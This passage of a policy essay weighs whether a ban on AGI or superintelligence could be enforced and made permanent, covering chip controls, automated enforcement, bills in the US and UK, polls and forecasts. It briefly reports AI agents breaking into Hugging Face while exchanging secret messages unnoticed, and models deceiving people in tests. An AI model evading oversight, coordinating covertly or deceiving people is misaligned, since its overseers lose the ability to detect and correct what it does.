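They also argue that tyranny is more likely without a ban, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to people who oppose a ban only because they fear dictatorship. It is weaker in the long run, because millions of people already know the basics of AI. A single good idea, published anonymously, could reduce the computation needed for AGI, and inspectors could not make people forget it.

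### Why chips help the enforcers

Very few companies can make AI chips, though Matthew Barnett's argument assumes they are an ordinary product whose price keeps falling. Epoch AI says that TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three companies make the fast memory they use. Scher guesses that about three factories produce all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so a state that defied the ban couldn't quickly set up a rival industry.

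Large projects are also easy to see. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, and 100,000 of them use as much as a small city. They need transmission lines and cooling equipment that show up in satellite images. As long as AGI requires a project of that size, intelligence agencies have a good chance of finding it.

The chips people already own are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could pass the 10²⁴ limit in twelve days. The stock would shrink as chips broke down, if no new ones leaked from the factories. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that governments expecting a ban might secretly stockpile chips. He wants governments to start tracking chips now and to encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres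 instead of buying chips.

The rise and fall in price that Matthew Barnett describes is therefore only part of the problem, because a group in hiding can't buy chips at the market price if every sale requires approval. Controlling the factories that make specialised chips could keep a ban going well beyond the dates in the table, but only for as long as AGI can't be built on ordinary computers.

### Could AI enforce the ban?

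AI systems still allowed under a ban could do much of the enforcement. Existing models could compare a data centre's power use with its declared work, check training code against the approved list, and search sales records for missing chips. They could also review far more satellite images and scientific papers than human inspectors.

Monitoring people with AI is quickly getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of running AI at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5–10 every year. If it cost $1,000 a year to have AI watch one person (an invented figure), watching eight billion people would cost $8 trillion a year. If that price fell fivefold each year, it would be $64 billion after three years, which a few rich countries could easily afford. However, prices are falling partly because of the same progress in chips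 and software that a strict ban would stop. Governments could get cheaper monitoring by waiting to impose the ban, but evaders would then have cheaper AI too.

Enforcement could also be built into the chips. Scher and colleagues mention locks that would stop a chip from working unless several governments kept renewing its licence. If one country left the agreement, the others could stop renewing its licences, and its data centres would shut down without an airstrike. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good tamper-resistant monitoring would take two to five years to develop. But governments own or control many of the chips and would have years to look for ways around the locks.

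Automated enforcement could make a ban last much longer. Older dictatorships relied on huge numbers of police and informers, who could refuse orders or change sides. A government that used AI to watch people would need far fewer of them. Automated enforcement is therefore the strongest practical answer to the claim that no ban could last, but it is also the most likely way for a mistaken ban to become permanent.

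### Models that are already public

A ban can't recall a model that people have downloaded. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had published the weights. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a cheap hard drive.

The MIRI draft would let people keep using these models and ban only large improvements to them. But at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a legal private cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to train a forbidden new model and only about 73 days to exceed the 10²³ FLOP limit on improving an old one. Somebody with $500,000 of equipment could therefore break the limit on improvements with little risk of discovery. A lower limit on private clusters would help, but it would also extend inspections to smaller clusters, closer to what ordinary users own.

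A ban would be much harder to enforce if a publicly available model were already dangerous. Peter Barnett explains that developers may need 10,000–100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone can run it on a few. Governments would then have to control how people use small clusters as well as what models they train. Even an honest company couldn't prove to a rival state that it had deleted every copy of a secret model, because nobody has found a way to verify this.

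He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop other dangerous models. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI already makes AI progress about 1.7 times as fast, some of today's models may nearly meet that definition. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would have been technically sufficient in late 2025. It is less clear that the agreement would be sufficient now, and it might not be once AI can do most AI research, because tracking human researchers would then achieve very little.

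### Countries that refuse to join

The United States and China would both have to join the ban. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but did nothing to restrain others, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Together, the two could deny new AI chips and the machines for making them to countries that refused to join, while letting members keep using AI under inspection. That would probably persuade most governments to join. A small, poor state with no chip industry would find it hard to build AGI while training remained expensive.

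Threats would work much less well against a nuclear power. Bombing its data centres could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people, and its leaders would know that other countries were reluctant to take that risk. Sanctions might not stop such a country if it believed that AGI was safe, or that its survival depended on having AGI first. Peter Barnett fears that AI development will spread to more countries, and that fewer countries will follow Washington or Beijing. Either change would leave a future agreement with more holdouts.

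### A decade, a century or for ever

For a ban to last ten years, the cost of AGI would have to take at least that long to fall from $1 billion to $1 million. By the earlier formula, chips and software together could then improve by no more than a factor of two each year. Ho's best guess is that they now improve by a factor of about 15. A ban could probably reduce that to two if the United States and China agreed to it, inspectors controlled the chip factories, and most leading researchers obeyed the law. A ten-year ban therefore looks technically possible, as long as it begins before people can download AI that can do the research for them.

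For the same fall to take a century, combined progress would have to stay below about 7% a year. Governments would need to keep nearly all research into general AI stopped through several generations of politicians and at least a few serious international crises. Scrapping AI chips and closing the factories would make this easier. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what superintelligence requires, which would give others time to intervene. They decided against it because people would lose the AI they already use. Licence locks and automated monitoring might achieve something similar with fewer drawbacks, if nobody learned to defeat them.

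A thousand-year ban would need progress below 0.7% a year, and a permanent one could not allow any steady progress unless some physical limit kept the computing power needed for AGI high. The minimum needed may be very low. Matthew Barnett notes that a human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts. He calculates from an estimate of the brain's computing power that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in two years, and the MIRI draft would let anybody own them.

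A permanent ban would therefore require either halting improvements in computers and software or monitoring everyone who uses them. An automated surveillance state might keep up that monitoring for centuries, but for the ban to be permanent, the state would have to survive civil wars, corrupt officials and software faults for as long as people exist.

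## How far politics and public opinion have moved towards a ban

By early December 2026, no government had adopted a ban on AGI. Members of the US Congress and the British Parliament had introduced bills to forbid superintelligence, and some Canadian lawmakers had called for a treaty against it. Several groups of governments had signed declarations about keeping AI under control, but these don't oblige anyone to stop building it. Most other proposals are for managed development, which would let companies continue under rules.

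| Initiative (2026) | What it is | What it points to | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, US | Bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence, temporary pause on advanced AI | Not law |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, UK | Bill from a backbench MP | Ban | Not law, and the government opposes it |
| Canadian lawmakers' statement | Call | Ban by international agreement | Over 30 supporters |
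| Declaration by 22 countries at the UN | Declaration | Managed development | Adopted in September |
| Paris Call | Declaration by governments and companies | Managed development | Signed in November |
| UN Secretary-General's global framework | Call | Managed development | Requested within a year |
| Manchester Compact, UK | Proposed agreement | Managed development under lasting human control | Planned for 2027 |
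| Altman and Brockman's capability limits | Company proposal | Managed development, with possible halts | Under discussion |

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). This threshold is about three times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 and ten times the limit in the MIRI draft.

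The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies that did so would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company.

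Neither condition for ending the pause requires evidence that AI has become safe. A president who favoured AI could fill the posts, approve light rules and end the pause fairly quickly. A Congress that wanted the pause to continue could refuse to fund enough staff, and groups that wanted to hijack the pause, as Barnett feared, could do so just by holding up a budget.

### Why the bill could also forbid AGI

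The sponsors' summary of 3 September defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AGI would meet that definition because it matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The text of 23 September is narrower and, according to Stan, covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

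A system that only matched people at every task would fall outside the newer definition, but nobody is likely to build one. AI abilities are very uneven, as Astra's test results show. By the time a model matched people at its weakest tasks, it would probably beat them at most others, and the first AGI would then count as superintelligence under the bill.

If the courts or the department compared AI with an average adult, the definition might cover some models already on sale, but if they compared it with the leading expert in each field, an AGI could fall well short of the standard.

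The bill's second definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Stan describes the last of these only as a warning sign for officials to watch. If Roll Call is right, the ban could cover systems well short of AGI, since current models have already deceived people in tests.

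### Its prospects in Congress

In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill faced long odds because Republicans controlled Congress and legislators had struggled to agree on much milder rules. That was before the November midterm elections, but the midterms did not change the president, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

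Other legislators concerned about AI have mostly proposed weaker measures. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams reports would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying advanced systems, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Rep. Brad Sherman consulted Nate Soares when writing a bill on AI threats, but his office says a future pause is unlikely.

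Some legislation would also prepare for AGI rather than prevent it. One bill would require senior Pentagon officials to write a strategy for adopting AGI, according to BillTrack50's summary. A Congress that banned AGI for companies might still want the armed forces to have it.

Some current employees of AI companies have endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is weaker than supporting the bill's permanent prohibition. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and asked for a more measured approach.

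The bill may matter more in the 2028 presidential campaign than in Congress. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives see the ban as a top priority for potential Democratic candidates. Cappelletti names two possible candidates who had recently acted on AI. Governor Wes Moore announced a plan to regulate it, and Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. A ban would become much more likely if a major party's nominee promised one, but so far the leading alternatives to a ban are forms of regulation.

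### Britain and Canada

The British campaign began before the American bill. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, so it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other.

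ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its danger to the state rather than by comparison with human minds. It covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. People who develop it could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined up to the greater of £18 million and 10% of their worldwide turnover.

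An AGI that posed no such danger would seem legal, but other clauses might forbid it. The draft makes it an offence to try to materially improve certain skills in AI, including hacking, manipulating people and acquiring money without meaningful human direction. It also outlaws automating AI research. Since an AGI could do nearly all the cognitive work that hackers, salespeople and AI researchers do, a developer could hardly build one without breaking these rules.

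The draft does partly protect against overshoot. Ministers would have to explain why the precautions they impose on developers restrict no more than the danger requires, and review that reasoning at least every six months. These duties don't apply to the ban on superintelligence itself.

The bill has almost no chance of becoming law in its present form. Private members' bills very rarely pass, because they lack parliamentary time and government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, but the government refused (The Next Web, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, 2026). Ministers left open narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

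Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, normally the first full debate, on 13 November. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a forthcoming debate as the first of its kind, which suggests that MPs had not debated the bill. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, also wants the government to restrict superintelligence and seek an international agreement.

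ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. More than 30 MPs and senators from several parties supported it at its launch, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. Days later, on 4 June 2026, the government published a national AI strategy. The leader of the NDP (2026), a left-wing opposition party, complained that the strategy promised a massive boost to business use of AI and too few guardrails.

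These numbers are still small. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* counts more than 125 British supporters of the group's wider campaign, fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses of Parliament. The Canadian supporters make up about 7% of the Canadian Parliament. ControlAI had briefed more than 120 Canadian lawmakers, so roughly a quarter of those it reached may have signed. That is a high rate for such a drastic policy, but the group presumably started with the most sympathetic people, and signing a statement is a much smaller commitment for a politician than voting for a ban.

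### What governments say together

In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring at the UN that people must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" the next day, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common testing standards. Aguirre (2026) describes that week in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. In November, Guterres went further and asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). All of these statements assume that AI development will continue.

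The Paris Call of 9 November is similar, and does not prohibit its signatories from building superintelligence. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

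On 30 November, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, disclosure and independent checks. These measures would manage AI development, but if superintelligence proved uncontrollable, a rule that humans must always stay in control would forbid it for as long as that remained true.

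That principle has no end date, unlike a moratorium that runs until scientists reach a consensus. But it would still allow a superintelligence that people could control, so it would be a permanent ban only if control were impossible or nobody could prove it was possible.

### The limits that Altman and Brockman propose

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* also reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

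This is managed development, since companies would normally satisfy a limit by improving safety and then continuing. It could still lead to a long halt if companies reached a limit and couldn't show that their safeguards worked. The effect would depend on who judged the evidence. If the companies did, they would be tempted to approve one another's safeguards too easily, while an outside regulator might demand proof that nobody could give.

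OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He expects it to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding success at tasks and might make it more dangerous without lowering its perplexity. A bad measure could also make restrictions go too far, by stopping a harmless model that predicts text well.

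### Washington, Beijing and the money

President Trump rejects the premise of a ban. He told the UN in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He wants the US to beat China to the technology that Sanders wants to outlaw. His administration has restricted particular models, as it did in June, but has shown no wish to stop AI development as a whole. Sanders thinks Trump mainly worries about the economic effects of a slowdown.

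China's public position also gives little support to a ban. *AI Bill* (2026), from the culture magazine Stanisland Magazine, reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay on slowing down by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". It also reports that President Xi Jinping said he believes AI will always remain under human control. Xi could use that belief to justify strict rules or to dismiss the danger. Neither remark rules out a limited agreement, and Rep. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants one covering basic inspections and safety standards.

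Investors could lose enormous sums if AGI were banned. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November, in the largest stock market debut on record, and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices. The US economy could survive losing that, but shareholders, builders and chipmakers would lobby hard against a ban.

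Industry money is a weaker obstacle to a ban on superintelligence alone than to a pause on all advanced AI. Under the narrower ban, companies could keep selling their current models, and some might welcome a rule that stopped rivals from overtaking them. The broader pause would hurt them much more because their valuations depend on future models.

### What the polls measure

Polls find wide support for restricting superintelligence, but they often combine people who never want it with people who would accept it once it was safe. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% wanted developers either to wait until superhuman AI was proven safe and controllable or never to build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% figure is good evidence of public opposition to rushing development, but it doesn't measure support for a permanent ban.

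In January 2025, YouGov asked more than 2,000 British adults more directly about prohibition, in a poll for ControlAI whose results TIME published. It found that 60% would outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% would require developers to prove that systems were safe before releasing them. At least 47% must have supported both policies (87 + 60 − 100). Respondents could support a ban as a temporary measure, so 60% is an upper estimate of support for a permanent one.

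Both organisations campaign for restrictions, and both polls are older than the incidents of summer 2026. Many respondents had probably thought little about the subject. ControlAI says most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks, and ordinary voters are unlikely to know more. Respondents might answer differently if a politician told them a ban would delay new medicines, or that China would carry on developing AGI.

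Agreeing with a pollster is also very different from choosing a candidate because of AI. Cappelletti cites a 2026 survey by the polling centre AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, which found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the rise. The poll also found wider worries about the local impact of data centres. These concerns may affect votes sooner than fear of extinction does, because people can see a data centre and may blame it for their electricity bills.

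Politicians could use such complaints to build a majority for restrictions, for example through bills like Sanders's March 2026 bill in the U.S. Senate to stop new data centres. But voters who want fewer data centres nearby might be satisfied if companies built them elsewhere or paid for the power. The poll therefore gives little reason to expect voters to punish a politician who opposed a ban on superintelligence.

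### Whether the incidents changed anything

The break-in at Hugging Face gave supporters of a ban their best example. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes the agents' secret messages and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised to stop development if they could not make it safe. A UN-backed scientific panel cited the hack when it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling".

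Most of the campaigns started before the hack, however. The Statement on Superintelligence dates from October 2025, the Lords debate from January 2026, and the Canadian campaign from about the start of June. But the hack probably helped to turn proposals into bills and brought in politicians who might otherwise have stayed away.

British policy offers a rough comparison. In July 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government was preparing a bill to make regulation support growth, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By September ministers were exploring measures against particular security risks, and by the end of November the prime minister was warning about losing control of AI. The government's tone had changed a great deal, but it still opposed a ban. In October it could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address, according to *UK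 wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Amodei's essay and the release of Astra fell in the same period, so the incidents are only one possible cause of the change in tone.

It is harder to tell whether the incidents changed public opinion. The older polls on prohibition provide a baseline, but pollsters would need to ask the same questions again after July 2026 for a fair comparison. The rise in AP-NORC's figures doesn't help answer this, because a hacking incident would not make people worry about the environment.

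So far, the incidents have strengthened demands for testing, disclosure and control much more than they have produced commitments to a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another "warning shot". A break-in by about a thousand agents did not lead any legislature to pass a ban, but a more destructive incident might.

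### Signs of a real move towards prohibition

More signatures on open letters would be weak evidence that a ban was coming. Much stronger evidence would be Republicans co-sponsoring the Sanders–Casar bill, a committee approving it, or the British government writing its own version. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, has attended a conference on AI with Sanders, so the beginnings of an alliance exist outside Congress. Funding for inspectors would also be good evidence, because a government that expects to enforce a ban has to pay people to do it.

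For a ban to work worldwide, the United States and China would have to accept constraints they have so far avoided, such as registering their chips, letting foreign inspectors into data centres or stopping a large training run while the other side checked. A joint declaration that humans should control AI would be welcome, but both countries could sign it and keep racing. If share prices fell after a bill progressed, that would also be a sign that investors saw a ban as a serious possibility.

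None of this would show that a ban was likely to be permanent. Better evidence would be legislators removing the conditions for lifting it, or refusing to add any, and voters still supporting it after hearing that experts consider superintelligence safe. Pollsters could test voters' views now by offering "never" and "not until it is safe" as separate answers, then asking those who chose "never" whether any evidence would change their minds.

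## How probable a permanent ban is

Forecasters and pollsters have rarely distinguished a permanent ban from one that lasts until AGI is safe. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the chance that humanity never builds AGI because governments forbid it. Bostrom came closest in 2023, when he called a permanent ban unlikely but gave no number. A prediction market could hardly settle the question, because bets on "never" could not pay out while humanity might still build AGI. Existing forecasts concern treaties, moratoriums and delays, and almost all of them could prove correct even if a ban later collapsed.

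### What the existing forecasts measure

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett gives a 10–50% chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. That estimate is not the chance of a permanent ban, because it includes restrictions that eventually end, such as a licensing system that held AGI back from 2030 to 2041 and then approved it. Barnett also gives no deadline for the restrictions to begin.

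In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates about a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before what he calls the point of no return, when people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If the US government opened negotiations immediately, he would give them only a 15% chance of success. His 40% estimate is higher because an alarming disaster or a more willing American government could come later. The pause he has in mind is a slowdown with mutual inspections, which he thinks could gain 20–50 years. He is less optimistic about a complete stop, which small groups elsewhere could eventually evade.

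Two websites offer forecasts with firm deadlines. Metaculus combines the predictions of volunteers, and Manifold is a prediction market where people mostly bet play money. The treaty figures below come from Metaculus, including its collection *Forecasting AI Futures*. The last two rows come from Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* and Manifold's *Will the United States ban AI research by the end of 2037?*

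| Event | Chance | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030 | 5% | 110 | June 2026 |
| US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 16% for 2030, 25% for 2035 | 22 | October 2025 |
| US and China sign such a treaty | 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2040 | 26 | October 2025 |
| International moratorium on frontier AGI development before 2034 | 23% | 9 | March 2026 |
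| US bans some general AI research by the end of 2037 | 20% | 97 | April 2025 |

The moratorium market is the closest to a forecast of a worldwide ban. It would pay out only if the United States, China, the EU and Britain all adopted binding, enforced limits, or if a smaller coalition did so and committed itself to enforcing them on everyone else. But a moratorium that ended after a month would still count. The market also had only nine traders, so one person could have moved the price a long way. Its creator, Kendiukhov, warns in *AI Doom Markets* that too few people trade in many such markets.

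The other questions have criteria that are easier to meet. The American market would resolve yes even if everyone considered the ban ineffective. A treaty that only monitored AI development would count for the second and third rows, which probably explains much of the gap between their figures and the 5% in the first row.

Forecasters became more doubtful about treaties during 2025. In January, 19 people answering Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance of a signature by 2030 and 59% by 2035. By October, the forecasts were 26% and 40%. The 2030 forecast on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) fell less, from 19% in July to 16% in October. All of these forecasts predate the incidents of summer 2026.

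Small differences between the forecasts probably mean little. In May 2026, Manifold traders gave an 8% chance that the United States and China would restrict frontier AI research because of extinction risk before 2027. A month later, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance to a treaty limiting AGI, even though it had three more years to happen.

Forecasters may also underestimate how quickly people react to a scare. In June 2026, the market in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* put the chance of such a pause before 2027 at 13%. In July, a break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause training, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November. This is weak evidence about treaties, however, because a company can pause on its own.

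Forecasters think milder measures are much more likely than bans. The median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In July 2026, 86 people forecasting on Metaculus gave a 35% chance that a new international organization focused on AI safety, with at least three G7 members, would be created before 2029.

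### Regulation as one obstacle among ten

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made an early estimate of how likely regulation was to delay AGI. They listed ten things that would have to happen for AI to do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They expected governments to act once cheap thinking machines threatened jobs and national security, and gave a 30% chance that human regulation would derail progress. They gave a separate 10% chance that AI itself would cause a delay, for instance if an expensive early AGI warned people to slow down.

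The 30% covers any regulation that pushes this kind of AGI past 2043, even by a year. It also assumes that the technical steps have succeeded, so it isn't the overall chance that regulation delays AGI. Multiplying all ten factors gave a 0.4% chance of this kind of AGI by 2043. If regulation had been certain not to interfere, the result would have been only about 0.6%. The largest obstacle was the cost of running AGI, which was given a 16% chance of falling far enough.

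Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. The description of the Manifold market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* calls this the multiple stage fallacy, which means making an event look improbable by splitting it into many supposedly necessary steps. Multiplying three factors is less prone to this problem, but the result can still be wrong if people guess each factor separately.

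### From a first ban to a permanent one

The chance of a permanent ban is the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. "Adopted" means that at least one leading AI power forbids AGI with no end date, and "worldwide and effective" means that every state capable of building AGI then obeys the ban or fails to get around it. The figures below are illustrative.

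| Case | Adopted before AGI | Worldwide and effective | Never ends | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 10% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Middle | 20% | 25% | 5% | 0.25% |
| High | 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% |

The results range from one in 20,000 to one in 20. The middle case gives one in 400.

The 20% for adoption in the middle case matches Manifold's figure for an American ban by the end of 2037, but AGI may well arrive before then. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030. If the chance of an American ban were spread evenly over the years, the chance of one by that date would be about 7%, and by the end of 2027 about 2%. An even spread probably understates the chance of a ban before AGI, because alarm should rise as AGI gets closer. The high case uses the top of Barnett's range, which is generous because much of that range covers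 temporary delays.

Alexander's 15% estimate is a rough guide to how likely other countries would be to follow an American ban. It covers only China, and it concerns a pause, which China might accept more readily than an indefinite ban. Other countries would be more likely to follow after a disaster.

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop on how a lasting pause might come about. In one scenario, terrorists use a GPT-5-level model to blackmail politicians in several countries. The resulting scandal leads the United States to propose a treaty against training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the limit in the MIRI draft. China resists, then complies because its supply of AI chips depends on joining. The participants assumed that China was at least five years behind, but Amodei now puts the gap at 6–12 months. If he is right, China has more to lose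 by stopping than they assumed and may be harder to pressure.

### How long a ban would survive

If a ban has the same chance h of ending every year, the chance that it lasts T years is

(1 − h)^T

| Yearly chance of ending | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 13% | About one in 600 million |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
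| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A ban can therefore look secure to the people living under it and still be almost certain to end within a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to have only about a 0.07% chance of ending each year.

Nobody knows what h, the chance that a ban ends in any given year, would be. Suppose it is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%. A ban's chance of lasting a thousand years is almost zero at 2% and about 37% at 0.1%, so overall it is about 18%. Using the average h of 1.05% would wrongly give about 0.003%. Almost all of the chance of a very long ban comes from the most durable kinds of ban, even if they are unlikely.

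### When a ban gets stronger with age

A ban, like a pause, becomes locked in only if it gets harder to end over time. If its yearly chance of ending starts at 2% and halves every 25 years, the ban has about a 37% chance of never ending. That figure falls to about 13% if the yearly chance halves every 50 years, and to about 2% if it halves every century.

However, a ban can be permanent only if its yearly chance of ending falls quickly enough that the chances add up to a finite total over all future time. Suppose the chance is 1/(50 + t) in year t, which starts at about 2% and keeps shrinking. The chance of the ban lasting T years is then 50/(50 + T), which is 33% for a century, 5% for a millennium and 0.5% for 10,000 years. This ban is certain to end eventually, even though it gets safer every year.

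Another way to estimate the last factor is to imagine a race. Each year a ban has a chance h of ending and a chance k of becoming fully locked in. The chance that lock-in comes first is

k/(h + k)

In the middle case, h is 2% and k is 0.1%, which gives about 5%. The low case uses 5% for h and 0.05% for k, and the high case uses 1% and 0.25%. No ban on a technology has ever become fully locked in, so there is no good evidence for any of these values of k, and the last factor is the least certain of the three.

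Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that inventing AGI could make extreme kinds of lock-in technologically feasible. If they are right, a government that prevented AGI would give up the best tool for making its rule permanent. It might secretly build AGI to enforce the ban on everyone else, but then the ban would have failed to prevent AGI. The argument lowers the probability of a permanent ban but doesn't rule one out, because narrow AI might be good enough at surveillance to keep a ban going for a very long time.

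### Disasters raise all three factors

The middle case could be too low because the same event might raise every factor. For example, there might be a 10% chance of an AI disaster so frightening that the factors become 80%, 70% and 20%. In the remaining 90% of cases, they might be 13%, 25% and 5%. The overall chance of adoption would still be about 20%, but the chance of a permanent ban would be about 1.3%, roughly five times the middle case, with nearly nine-tenths of it coming from cases where the disaster happens.

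The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts' median estimate is a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, they give even odds that it comes by 2035. Many events of that size would be far too small to frighten the whole world into a ban. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, a disaster or near-disaster will scare people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or Covid-19 in March 2020.

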